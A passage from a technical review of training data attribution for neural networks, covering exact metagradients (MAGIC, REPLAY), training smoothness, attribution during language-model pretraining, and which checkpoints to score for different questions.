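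Storage is again the obstacle. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) solved it in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* with REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few training states and recomputes the others when it needs them. Training from a saved state reproduces the later states exactly, as long as the data order and all other random choices stay the same.

For a run of 1,000 steps, REPLAY can save a state every 100 steps on the first pass. To work backwards through the last 100 steps, it reruns them from step 900 and saves a state every 10 steps. It then reruns the last 10 steps and saves every state. After differentiating through those 10 steps, it deletes their states and repeats the process for the 10 steps before them. By the formulas in the paper, this takes about four times as many training steps as the original run and stores around 30 states at a time.

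In practice, one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), offers an alternative that recomputes less and stores more, with storage growing as the square root of the number of steps.

### Forecasting one particular run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses REPLAY for attribution. It fixes the initialisation and data order, so a given set of data weights always produces the same model. This removes the noise between retrained models and makes it possible, in principle, to predict retraining perfectly. Most earlier methods instead predict an average over random runs.

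They trained a ResNet-9 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 12 epochs (600 steps). They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,608 passages of Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on around 300,000 instruction examples. For Gemma they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They then removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with everything else unchanged, and compared the results with the forecasts.

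With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Existing methods reached only 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC's predicted losses were also the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure. The predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, as expected of a first-order estimate.

Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with their own implementation. They retrained 400 times and averaged over 50 test passages.

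| Method | LDS |
| --- | --- |
| MAGIC (exact derivative) | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.257 |
| TrackStar (influence functions with compressed gradients) | 0.184 |

The first-order forecast is therefore accurate in this experiment, and the weaker methods lose accuracy through their approximations. But the comparison favours MAGIC, because SOURCE estimates the average effect over random batch orders, while these retrainings repeat a single order. EK-FAC performed much better for GPT-2 when Vary and colleagues averaged both its influence scores and the retraining results over many runs. So some of the gap in the table comes from variation between runs that the other methods don't try to predict.

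### Why the training recipe must be smooth

An exact derivative describes only infinitely small changes, and a run can respond very differently to slightly larger ones. Suppose gradient descent with infinitely small steps is run on the one-parameter loss $\frac{1}{4}(\theta^2 - 1)^2$, which has minima at $-1$ and $+1$ and a local maximum at 0. A run that starts at 0.001 and lasts for time 10 ends at 0.999. The derivative of the end point with respect to the starting point is 2.05, so it predicts that shifting the start by $-0.002$ will move the end by about $-0.004$. But the shifted run starts at $-0.001$, on the other side of the maximum, and ends at $-0.999$.

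The derivative is correct here, but it does not help predict the effect of a change that large. This problem does not arise for a run that starts at 0.1, because the same shift leaves it on the same side.

Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training recipes often gave infinite metagradients that did not help improve the training setup. They call a recipe "metasmooth" if small changes to its inputs cause only small changes in the metagradient. To measure this, they train once normally, once with a small change to the inputs, and once with a change twice as large. They check whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. The score averages this agreement over all parameters, giving more weight to those that move more, and ranges from −1 to 1.

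On ResNet-9, four changes made training smoother:

- larger batches
- a wider network
- a smaller scale for the network's final outputs
- batch normalisation before each layer's nonlinearity instead of after it (batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread in the batch)

These changes reduced accuracy slightly, and the smoothest recipes were still close to the best accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues found the changes by trying a fixed list of options, so the experiment doesn't explain why each one helps. They also perturbed the pixels of 1,000 training images in one random direction. Attribution needs the outcome to be smooth in the data weights, and the outcome could respond differently to changes in those.

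Adam has a more specific problem because it divides each parameter's step by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the running average of the squared gradient. The slope of the square root is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which is 50 million when $v = 10^{-16}$, so a tiny $v$ can make the derivatives of the training run enormous. Using $\sqrt{v + \epsilon_{\text{root}}}$ instead limits the slope, to at most 500 when $\epsilon_{\text{root}} = 10^{-6}$.

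This constant also changes training. If a parameter's gradients are usually around $10^{-4}$, setting the constant to $10^{-6}$ makes its steps about ten times smaller, and setting it to $10^{-4}$ makes them about a hundred times smaller. Quirke and colleagues describe the setting as sensitive.

Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could also make a run smooth by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the initialisation. In the two-valley example, this is like starting after the parameter has moved away from the hill. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that small nudges matter most at the beginning of training. But the scores then leave out the data's influence during those first steps.

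### A model learning arithmetic

*MathaMAGICal* tests exact derivatives on language models pre-trained from scratch, which the MAGIC experiments did not cover. The models have 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of their training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", verbal procedures and code traces. The models trained on problems that multiply and then add, and were tested on 200 problems that add and then multiply. The 86M model solved 189 of them after 30,518 steps, and the 152M model solved all 200.

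The researchers first tried to differentiate through the whole 86M run. The running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of $10^{53}$ to $10^{66}$ over the run. 32-bit arithmetic can only store numbers up to about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and 44.7% of the scores came out infinite or undefined.

They then repeated the calculation, clipping the running derivative whenever it became too large. All the scores were now finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With 12 retrained subsets per seed, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so the test rules out an almost perfect forecast but not a moderately good one. Clipping also changes the derivative, so these results don't show how well the exact one would have predicted retraining.

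Differentiating through short windows of training worked much better. The researchers continued training the 152M model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints, on text the model had not seen, and differentiated through only those steps. To check the scores, they removed a random 1% of the text blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint, repeating this 48 times for each window.

| Starting step | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
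| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

The forecast was least accurate when the model was just beginning to solve the problems. Under the theory of stagewise learning, influence should change fastest at this point, but the evidence comes from one window of one run. The scores also predict changes in the loss rather than the jump in accuracy. The number of solved problems barely changed within a window (in one case from 1 to 8).

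For the 86M model, the forecasts failed within a few hundred steps. With 256 text blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100-step windows, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. At the growth rate from the full run, the derivative would increase only about sixfold over 400 steps, so numerical overflow can't be the cause. The first-order forecast itself seems to break down long before overflow.

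Batch size also mattered. The LDS was 0.08 with 64 blocks per step and at least 0.97 with 512. But the 512-block windows were only 25 steps long, so the researchers don't claim to know whether batch size or window length had the larger effect. Without $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ the scores were not finite, while setting it to $10^{-6}$ gave an LDS of 0.96. With $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$, the model didn't learn arithmetic at all.

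This kind of score sums an example's effects over every step in a window of training, so it is defined only once we specify the window. In the run with four quadratic losses, the exact first-order effect of removing $b = 5$ is −0.548 if we remove it from the whole run and −0.306 if we remove it only from the second half.

The choice of window can also distort comparisons between kinds of data. In windows that continued from fully trained 86M models, web text looked more influential than before and worked examples less so. The models had already been trained on all the arithmetic in those windows but not on the web text, and the researchers think this explains the change.

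### Scores for many test examples

A metagradient covers all the training examples but only one test loss, so scoring 500 test examples takes 500 replays. Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC is much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single CIFAR-10 test image. But its computation grows in proportion to the number of test images, while the computation for the other two stays roughly constant.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replays by using each one for many test examples. A replay can start from a weighted mixture of test gradients instead of a single one, and because differentiation is linear, it returns the same mixture of the scores. An extra forward pass after each replay measures how closely every test example's scores align with the mixture. The method then estimates each example's scores as the best combination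 of the mixtures measured so far.

They propose two ways of choosing the mixtures. MAGE is designed to minimize the total squared error in the scores, while SPELL gives every test example equal importance, which suits the LDS better. The table shows SPELL's results for 500 test examples with 1% of the training data removed.

| Replays | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | GPT-2-style model on short stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
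| 50 | 0.335 | 0.393 |
| 100 | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| 500 (exact scores) | 0.909 | 0.995 |

A fifth of the replays gives about half of the exact method's LDS. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, MAGE had a relative error of only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34. MAGE can have a low total error and still estimate the scores of most images badly, because in a set of 1,000 test images, a quarter of them accounted for 99% of the total squared size of the scores.

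The baselines in these experiments were other ways of choosing replays. The comparison didn't include EK-FAC or SOURCE, so we can't tell whether a few shared replays are better than a good approximate method that uses the same amount of computation.

### How far ahead can an exact derivative predict?

Schioppa and colleagues argued that influence scores predict only a limited number of further steps. The exact derivatives show that this is not true of every run.

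| Run | Steps | LDS with exact derivatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuning | 256 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, Ilyas and Engstrom | 600 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9, Chen and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.91 |
| 152M model, windows during pre-training | 100 | 0.86–0.99 |
| 86M model, windows during pre-training | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 86M model, windows during pre-training | 200 | 0.28 |
| 86M model, windows during pre-training | 400 | −0.08 |

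The ResNet-9 forecast stayed accurate over 2,000 steps with 500 images removed at once, but the forecast for the 86M model failed after a few hundred steps. So the number of steps alone doesn't determine whether a derivative's forecast will be accurate.

The successful long runs were image classifiers trained with plain gradient descent and momentum, on batches of 500 or 1,000 images. One of the successful short runs fine-tuned a pre-trained model with a learning rate of only 0.000005. The 86M model was still early in pre-training and used AdamW, a version of Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0002. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most.

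The amount of data removed also matters. In the 2,000-step ResNet-9 runs, the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the images instead of 1%. In the fine-tuning experiment, it stayed above 0.99 at both removal levels, which suggests the model's response to the data weights was still almost linear.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* removes one example from a single training step, continues the run with everything else unchanged, and compares the change in loss with an estimate that follows AdamW's updates. The estimates were more accurate at lower learning rates in both of the following models. On a small MNIST network, the rank correlation was 0.21 at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and 0.79 at $10^{-5}$. For Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, it was 0.28 at $6 \times 10^{-6}$ and 0.67 at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The estimates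 were also more accurate for examples closer to the end of the run.

This supports the idea that larger steps and longer runs make linear forecasts worse. However, their method builds on one that approximates the curvature, so some of the error could come from that approximation and not from the first-order forecast. They also found that estimates assuming plain gradient descent were less accurate in every setting. MAGIC avoids this problem by differentiating through the optimiser the run used.

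In a larger experiment, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly biosecurity text. At their batch size, one pass over the data takes about 1,000 steps. They used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the model's performance on a biosecurity test, then retrained without them. The test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The scores did find important tokens, but the experiment didn't test whether they predicted the size of the effect, or compare MAGIC with an attribution method that needs less compute.

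### What one fixed run cannot tell us

We can use a forecast for a single run to answer questions about a particular model, such as whether it would still make a certain mistake without some of its training data. Someone choosing data for a new run needs to know what will happen with a different seed. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect forecasts over many seeds would perfectly forecast the average outcome, but they don't estimate how many seeds this would take.

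The results in *MathaMAGICal* suggest that averaging could require many runs. Rankings of the same text blocks from different seeds of the 86M model had correlations between 0.00 and 0.08. Changing the batch size, the optimiser or $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. If the differences between runs are independent noise, the averaging formula of Vary and colleagues implies that a correlation of 0.08 would require about 49 runs to reach 90% of the best possible accuracy. Each run takes three to five times the computation of training, so the total for a single test loss would be about the same as training 150 to 250 models.

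Patterns across whole groups of data were more stable. When the skill first appeared, worked examples and single facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. The pattern also appeared with other seeds and training settings. Individual blocks in these groups therefore had strong effects in both directions, but this doesn't show that the groups were helpful overall.

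To measure each group's overall benefit, the researchers continued training the 152M model for eight epochs, leaving out one group at a time. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed random blocks. It solved 126 without single facts, 139 without code traces and 144 without verbal procedures. Ranking the groups by how much their removal hurt performance gives the same order as the scores, although four groups would match by chance one time in 24. Worked examples use the same format as the test, so removing them could hurt the model's ability to use the format as well as its arithmetic.

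Metagradients can improve the choice of training data even if rankings of individual examples don't carry over to a new training run. Engstrom and colleagues repeatedly computed metagradient scores, added copies of some examples that lowered a target loss, removed copies of some that raised it, and trained again. On DataComp, a benchmark for selecting image and caption data, this improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on random selection. The procedure uses only the sign of each score and recalculates them after every change, so it doesn't depend on one run's ranking staying accurate.

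For instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, the selected data raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1.3 percentage points over training on all the data, compared with 0.5 points for an earlier gradient-based selection method. But Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting, because they were adjusting the counts of about 270,000 training examples to reduce the loss on only a few target samples.

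## Which checkpoints should be used for a language model?

Developers usually pretrain a language model in one pass through a very large body of text, and often fine-tune it on other data afterward. Each pretraining document is therefore used in a single training step, perhaps a hundred thousand steps before the end. Most attribution studies still compute all their scores from the final weights.

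### Scoring only the final weights

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether text with high influence scores contains what a prediction depends on, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. For each property, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the matching sentences, to check that the model had learned the property from them. They then scored about five million sentences at the final checkpoint, using a plain gradient product and two versions of the influence formula. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the property. The experiment didn't vary the checkpoint, so it can't show whether earlier ones would have worked better.

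The same practice is common for fine-tuned models. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters for one epoch on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. They scored the examples at the trained weights, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. Another language model, acting as judge, gave the retrained model's answers a much lower rating for "evil". Retraining on only the highest-scoring examples raised the rating.

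Final weights were good enough for that task, but it was a favourable case. One epoch of LoRA fine-tuning is short, so the model probably changed much less after seeing an example than it would in pretraining. Separating harmful examples from ordinary ones is also easier than predicting how much a single document matters.

The main reason to use only one checkpoint is to save computation. The influence formula needs the gradient of every training example at the chosen weights, which takes about as much computation as another epoch of training. For a model trained for only one epoch, scoring the data at six checkpoints would take about as much computation as six more training runs. Sindlinger's team had to sample their corpus even for one checkpoint, and they left out SOURCE and MAGIC because neither scales well to many test examples.

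A score computed from the final weights is still meaningful for a model that saw each document once. In a long run with constant gradients and curvature, the effects on the weights of an example that appears at every step add up to the value in the influence formula. If the example appears at only one of $T$ steps, and every step is equally likely, its average effect is $1/T$ of that value, which is the formula times the example's weight in the training loss. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* generalizes this argument.

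The final-weights score is therefore an average over a document's possible positions in training, computed as if the model had been in its final state throughout. Two copies of a document get the same score even if one appeared at step 100 and the other at step 100,000.

### How long an example's influence lasts

To find out how much position matters, the researchers behind that derivation estimated the effect of removing an example from the one step that used it. They summarise each example's effect in a vector, which they call a data value embedding:

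$$e_t(z) = \eta_t\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

Here $H_s$ is the curvature of the summed batch loss at step $s$. The dot product of this vector with a test example's gradient at the final weights estimates how much the test loss would rise without $z$. This is the calculation behind SGD-influence, rearranged so that the same vectors work for any test example.

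The researchers approximate $H_s$ by adding up the outer products of the batch's gradients. Writing $g$ for the gradient of $z$ at step $t$ and $g'$ for the gradient of a later example $z'$ at step $s$, the definition becomes

$$e_t(z) = \eta_t\, g - \eta_t \sum_{s > t}\, \sum_{z' \in B_s} (g'^\top g)\; e_s(z').$$

The vectors can now be computed from the last step backwards. The sum also shows that influence fades because each later example with a similar gradient subtracts from the influence of $z$. In the researchers' illustration, an early document on quantum computing keeps its influence unless many others on the subject follow. Even then, the model may still retain the content, because the later documents cover the same material.

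This method avoids another pass through the data at the final weights, but it requires recording the gradients during training. The researchers compressed each gradient to 1,024 numbers per layer. For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, a large collection of English text, the records took 171 GB, so the full Pile would need about 17 TB. Turning the records into embeddings was about 16 times faster than preparing the influence-formula scores.

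On small MNIST networks trained with plain gradient descent, the estimates matched the effects of actual removals well. For a convolutional network, the Spearman correlation was 0.82 when the researchers removed an example from only the last epoch and 0.68 when they removed it from all ten.

For the Pythia model, the average influence of each batch on the final model's validation loss went through three phases. It was very high during roughly the first 2,000 steps, then low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end of training. The proposed explanation is that influence is high in the first phase because early gradients are large, and that afterward it depends on how many steps remain that can overwrite an example's effect.

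A simple calculation gives the same shape. Suppose early gradients are 100 times as long as later ones, and each step shrinks earlier updates by 0.02%. After 20,000 steps, 1.8% of an early update remains, which is 1.8 times the size of an update from the last step. An update from halfway through the run has shrunk to 0.14 times that size.

### Does the timing matter in practice?

The researchers also tested this by training models, which is stronger evidence than the curve. At each step, they drew twice as many candidates as they needed and kept those whose gradients at the current weights best matched the gradient of a validation batch. Selecting this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout, with less than a fifth of the extra computation. Selecting only in the initial phase, less than 4% of the run, gave about half of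 the improvement.

Those figures are hard to reconcile. If selection takes the same time at every step, a more than fivefold saving implies a run shorter than 22,500 steps. The first 2,000 steps would then be at least about 9% of the run, so either the early-only test used a shorter window or one of the figures is wrong. The experiment also doesn't test the embeddings, because it chose data by gradient similarity at the current weights.

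The curve's shape also depends on the learning rate, because the researchers divided each batch's influence by the rate at its step. The rate rose over the first 2,000 steps and then fell on a cosine schedule. If it rose linearly from zero, the rate at step 100 was 5% of its peak, and removing a batch there would matter much less than its score suggests. If the cosine schedule ended at zero, the rate was 2.4% of its peak by 90% of the way through the decay. The final rise in the curve is therefore not evidence that the last documents have the largest total effect.

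The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but the Pythia run used AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* tests the same backward calculation on GPT-2, trained further with AdamW on Wikipedia text. The calculation's scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.48 with the effects of actual removals, and the correlation was lowest at the highest learning rate, $10^{-4}$. A version that follows AdamW's own updates reached 0.73 to 0.84. The Pythia run had a peak rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, so its scores for individual documents may be even less accurate. Averages over whole batches are probably more reliable, but the three phases would be more convincing if the AdamW version also showed them.

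The phases also depend on whether training starts from scratch or from a pretrained model. GPT-2 trained from scratch showed all three phases on both of its datasets. When the researchers continued training a pretrained GPT-2, the final rise was absent on the Pile but appeared on a smaller Wikipedia dataset, which they think is because the model overfitted over three epochs. So the last data won't necessarily have the most influence when an existing model is trained further.

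### Measuring progress towards the final parameters

All of these scores need a test loss, and for a general-purpose model it is unclear which loss to use. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru et al., 2026) instead measures influence in parameter space. An example's contribution is how much its gradient update reduces the squared distance between the current and final parameters.

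Let $\Delta_t$ be the full update at step $t$, $\Delta_{t,z}$ the part that comes from example $z$, and $\theta_T$ the final parameters. Expanding the square gives

$$\text{contribution}(z) = 2\,\Delta_{t,z}^\top(\theta_T - \theta_t) - \Delta_{t,z}^\top \Delta_t.$$

An example's update scores higher the more it points towards the final parameters, and lower the more it overlaps with the rest of the batch's update. The scores in a batch add up to the exact reduction in squared distance to the final parameters.

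Suppose the four-example run takes one step from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and its final parameter is 1. The full update is 0.2, and the example with $b = 5$ accounts for 0.125 of it. The squared distance to the final parameter falls from 1 to 0.64, and that example contributes $2 \times 0.125 - 0.125 \times 0.2 = 0.225$ of the 0.36 reduction. The measure treats the end point as fixed at 1, although the run would have ended at 0.405 without that example.

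Nishida and colleagues can't see every step of a public training run, so they treat the interval between two saved checkpoints as a single step with one large batch. They compute the gradient of every example in the interval at the first checkpoint, and replace the single-step update $\Delta_t$ with the total parameter change across the interval. The method also assumes plain gradient descent, though Pythia models were trained with Adam.

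They checked this approximation on Pythia-70M by retraining three intervals of 1,000 steps and saving every state.

| Interval | Spearman correlation with the step-by-step calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.59 |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.81 |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.95 |

The approximation is least accurate early in training, when the parameters move furthest between checkpoints. Comparing it with the step-by-step calculation tests for error from the gaps between checkpoints, but not from the choice of optimiser, because both assume plain gradient descent.

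They then analysed 18 training runs from the Pythia family, with models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints per run. In the 1.4B model, the average contribution peaked at about step 40,000 of 143,000. For most of the first 70,000 steps, fewer than about 1% of examples pushed the model away from its final parameters, but 8–10% did near the end of training.

The kind of text that contributed most also changed during training. Scientific and computing texts made up much of the lowest-scoring 5% in the first half of training and became more common in the highest-scoring 5% later. Literary texts were more prominent early on. Text that a fully trained 12B model predicts poorly contributed relatively more in the middle of training. The shift from literature to science appeared across model sizes and random seeds, except in one run already known for unstable training.

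These results do not show that training on literature first would produce a better model, because distance between parameters is only loosely related to behaviour and the ranking depends on the chosen end point. Replacing the final checkpoint with one from step 140,000 barely changed the scores, but much earlier end points gave very different rankings. Nishida and colleagues also measured TracIn-style influence on the loss for particular subjects, instead of parameter distance, and did not consistently find the same shift.

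### Why the two accounts of the middle phase differ

The middle of training has little influence according to the data value embeddings, but most of the change in the model happens then according to Nishida and colleagues. Both can be true if documents in the middle change the model a lot but none of them is needed, because later documents would have made the same changes anyway.

In the four-example run with a length of 5, the first fifth of the run accounts for 87% of the reduction in squared distance to the final parameter, while the last fifth accounts for 63% of the effect of removing $b = 5$. Explaining how the model reached its final state therefore requires the early checkpoints, but the late ones are more informative about which data that state still depends on.

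### Is past influence a guide to what to train on next?

Neither measure identifies the data a developer should use next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that the examples with the most influence so far may not be the best ones to train on next. Data that helped a model gain an ability may add little once the model has it. Other data may have contributed little so far because the model lacked the skills to learn from it. The decision depends on how a particular data change would affect performance, given the current checkpoint, data mixture and remaining training budget.

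A document's gradient shrinks as the model learns from it. Suppose one document is a model's only source for a fact, and training on it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.99. The document has a large influence on the final model, because without it the probability would still be 0.1. But the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is about 90 times smaller on the final model than it was at first.

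The second half needs experiments, and Matlin and colleagues report none of their own. The best evidence for it is Lee and colleagues' test with induction data, where extra weight on the same kind of token delayed the development of an ability at some stages of training and sped it up at others. The shift towards scientific text in Pythia is consistent with some data becoming useful later, but it is only a correlation.

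*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* comes closer to a direct comparison. The offline method scores the data over a whole training run, then retrains from scratch on the best examples. The online method chooses the examples for each batch during a single run, by estimating how much each candidate would lower a validation loss $K$ steps later. The online method matched or beat the offline one in all four settings: two small MNIST networks, and Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on two sets of instructions.

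The best horizon was short and depended on the learning rate. On the simpler MNIST network, it was 5 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 steps at $10^{-3}$ and 25 steps at $10^{-4}$. A longer horizon captures more of an example's effect but adds more error from the first-order approximation.

This supports scoring at the current weights, but it doesn't show why offline scores do worse. Matlin and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that build up over a long run, though the cause might instead be that the value of the data changed. An offline ranking from exact derivatives would separate the two explanations.

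Past influence can still be a good guide to a new run that starts from scratch, because the new model has to learn the same things again. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients this way to improve training sets, recalculating the scores after each change. The warning applies mainly to developers who continue training an existing model, because the ranking then describes a model that has already learned from the data.

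Matlin and colleagues propose using influence rankings to find out what influential documents have in common, then selecting new data by that property without calculating influence again. They discuss an experiment on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. A more targeted method, which suppressed clusters of influential tokens during pretraining, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

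The token selections from the small model also worked for models with up to a billion parameters. But they marked particular tokens in the same corpus, so it is unclear whether the underlying property would help select new text. Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted if rules from attribution failed to beat less compute-intensive selectors, such as classifiers, on new data when both get the same total computation. That total has to include the computation used to discover the rules.

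### Selecting data during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning leaves less choice about the checkpoint, because the model generates its own training data during training. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score each generated answer by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient on a validation set of human-preferred solutions, both taken at the current weights. They discard answers with negative scores and weight the rest in proportion to their scores.

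They added this step to PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested five models on reasoning tasks. On a set of school maths problems, majority-vote accuracy was 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary PPO. The gain may come partly from the validation solutions, which add information to each update. They also didn't test whether older weights would have chosen worse answers.

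### Matching the checkpoint to the question

Explaining how a behaviour developed requires separate influence scores from several checkpoints, as in Lee and colleagues' work on Pythia. Data value embeddings can also be calculated at intermediate checkpoints to track a single document's influence during training.

In one example, the researchers used the same passage about a military video game to train and test GPT-2. After the first epoch, the most influential training passage was one about war history, because later steps had already reduced the influence of the identical passage. After the second and third epochs, the identical passage was the most influential.

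Checkpoints are most useful where the model changes quickly. Nishida and colleagues' early correlation of 0.59 suggests that gaps of 1,000 steps are too wide at the start of pretraining. Saving only the last few checkpoints of a run leaves no way to study that period.

Questions that span pretraining and fine-tuning are harder. Fine-tuning moves the model away from low loss on its pretraining text, so applying the influence formula to pretraining documents at the fine-tuned weights worsens the non-convergence problem. With LoRA, the added parameters did not exist during pretraining, so a pretraining document's gradient in those parameters shows what fine-tuning on the document would do, not what the document did during pretraining. Exact derivatives cover only the training steps that the calculation replays, so a score computed by replaying the fine-tuning run leaves out pretraining.

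SOURCE can treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments, but its two-stage tests used small image datasets. Using it for a language model requires at least one checkpoint from the end of pretraining, and preferably several from each stage.

| Question | Checkpoints | Method | Main assumption | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which data explains the final model? | The final one, ideally from several runs | Influence formula with accurate curvature and damping that matches the length of training | The final gradients and curvature represent the whole run | Retraining tests on small models; filtering harmful fine-tuning data (Kowal and colleagues); mostly relevant text in pretraining (Sindlinger and colleagues) |
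| Which data should the next training steps use? | The current one, with new scores as training continues | Gradient match with a validation set, a few steps ahead, following the actual optimiser | The validation set represents the goal, and short-term gains last | Online selection matched or beat offline selection in four settings (*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*); gains over PPO (Shu and colleagues) |
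| When did the model learn a behaviour? | Many, closest together where the behaviour changes | A separate score at each checkpoint, such as the Bayesian influence function or data value embeddings | The model changes little between checkpoints, and the test loss captures the behaviour | Agreement with known stages in a toy model and in Pythia; different effects of extra induction data at different times (Lee and colleagues) |
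| How did pretraining and fine-tuning data each contribute? | Several from each stage, including the end of pretraining | SOURCE with at least one segment per stage | Gradients and curvature are steady within a segment, and later training doesn't amplify earlier changes | Two-stage tests on image classifiers only (Bae and colleagues) |
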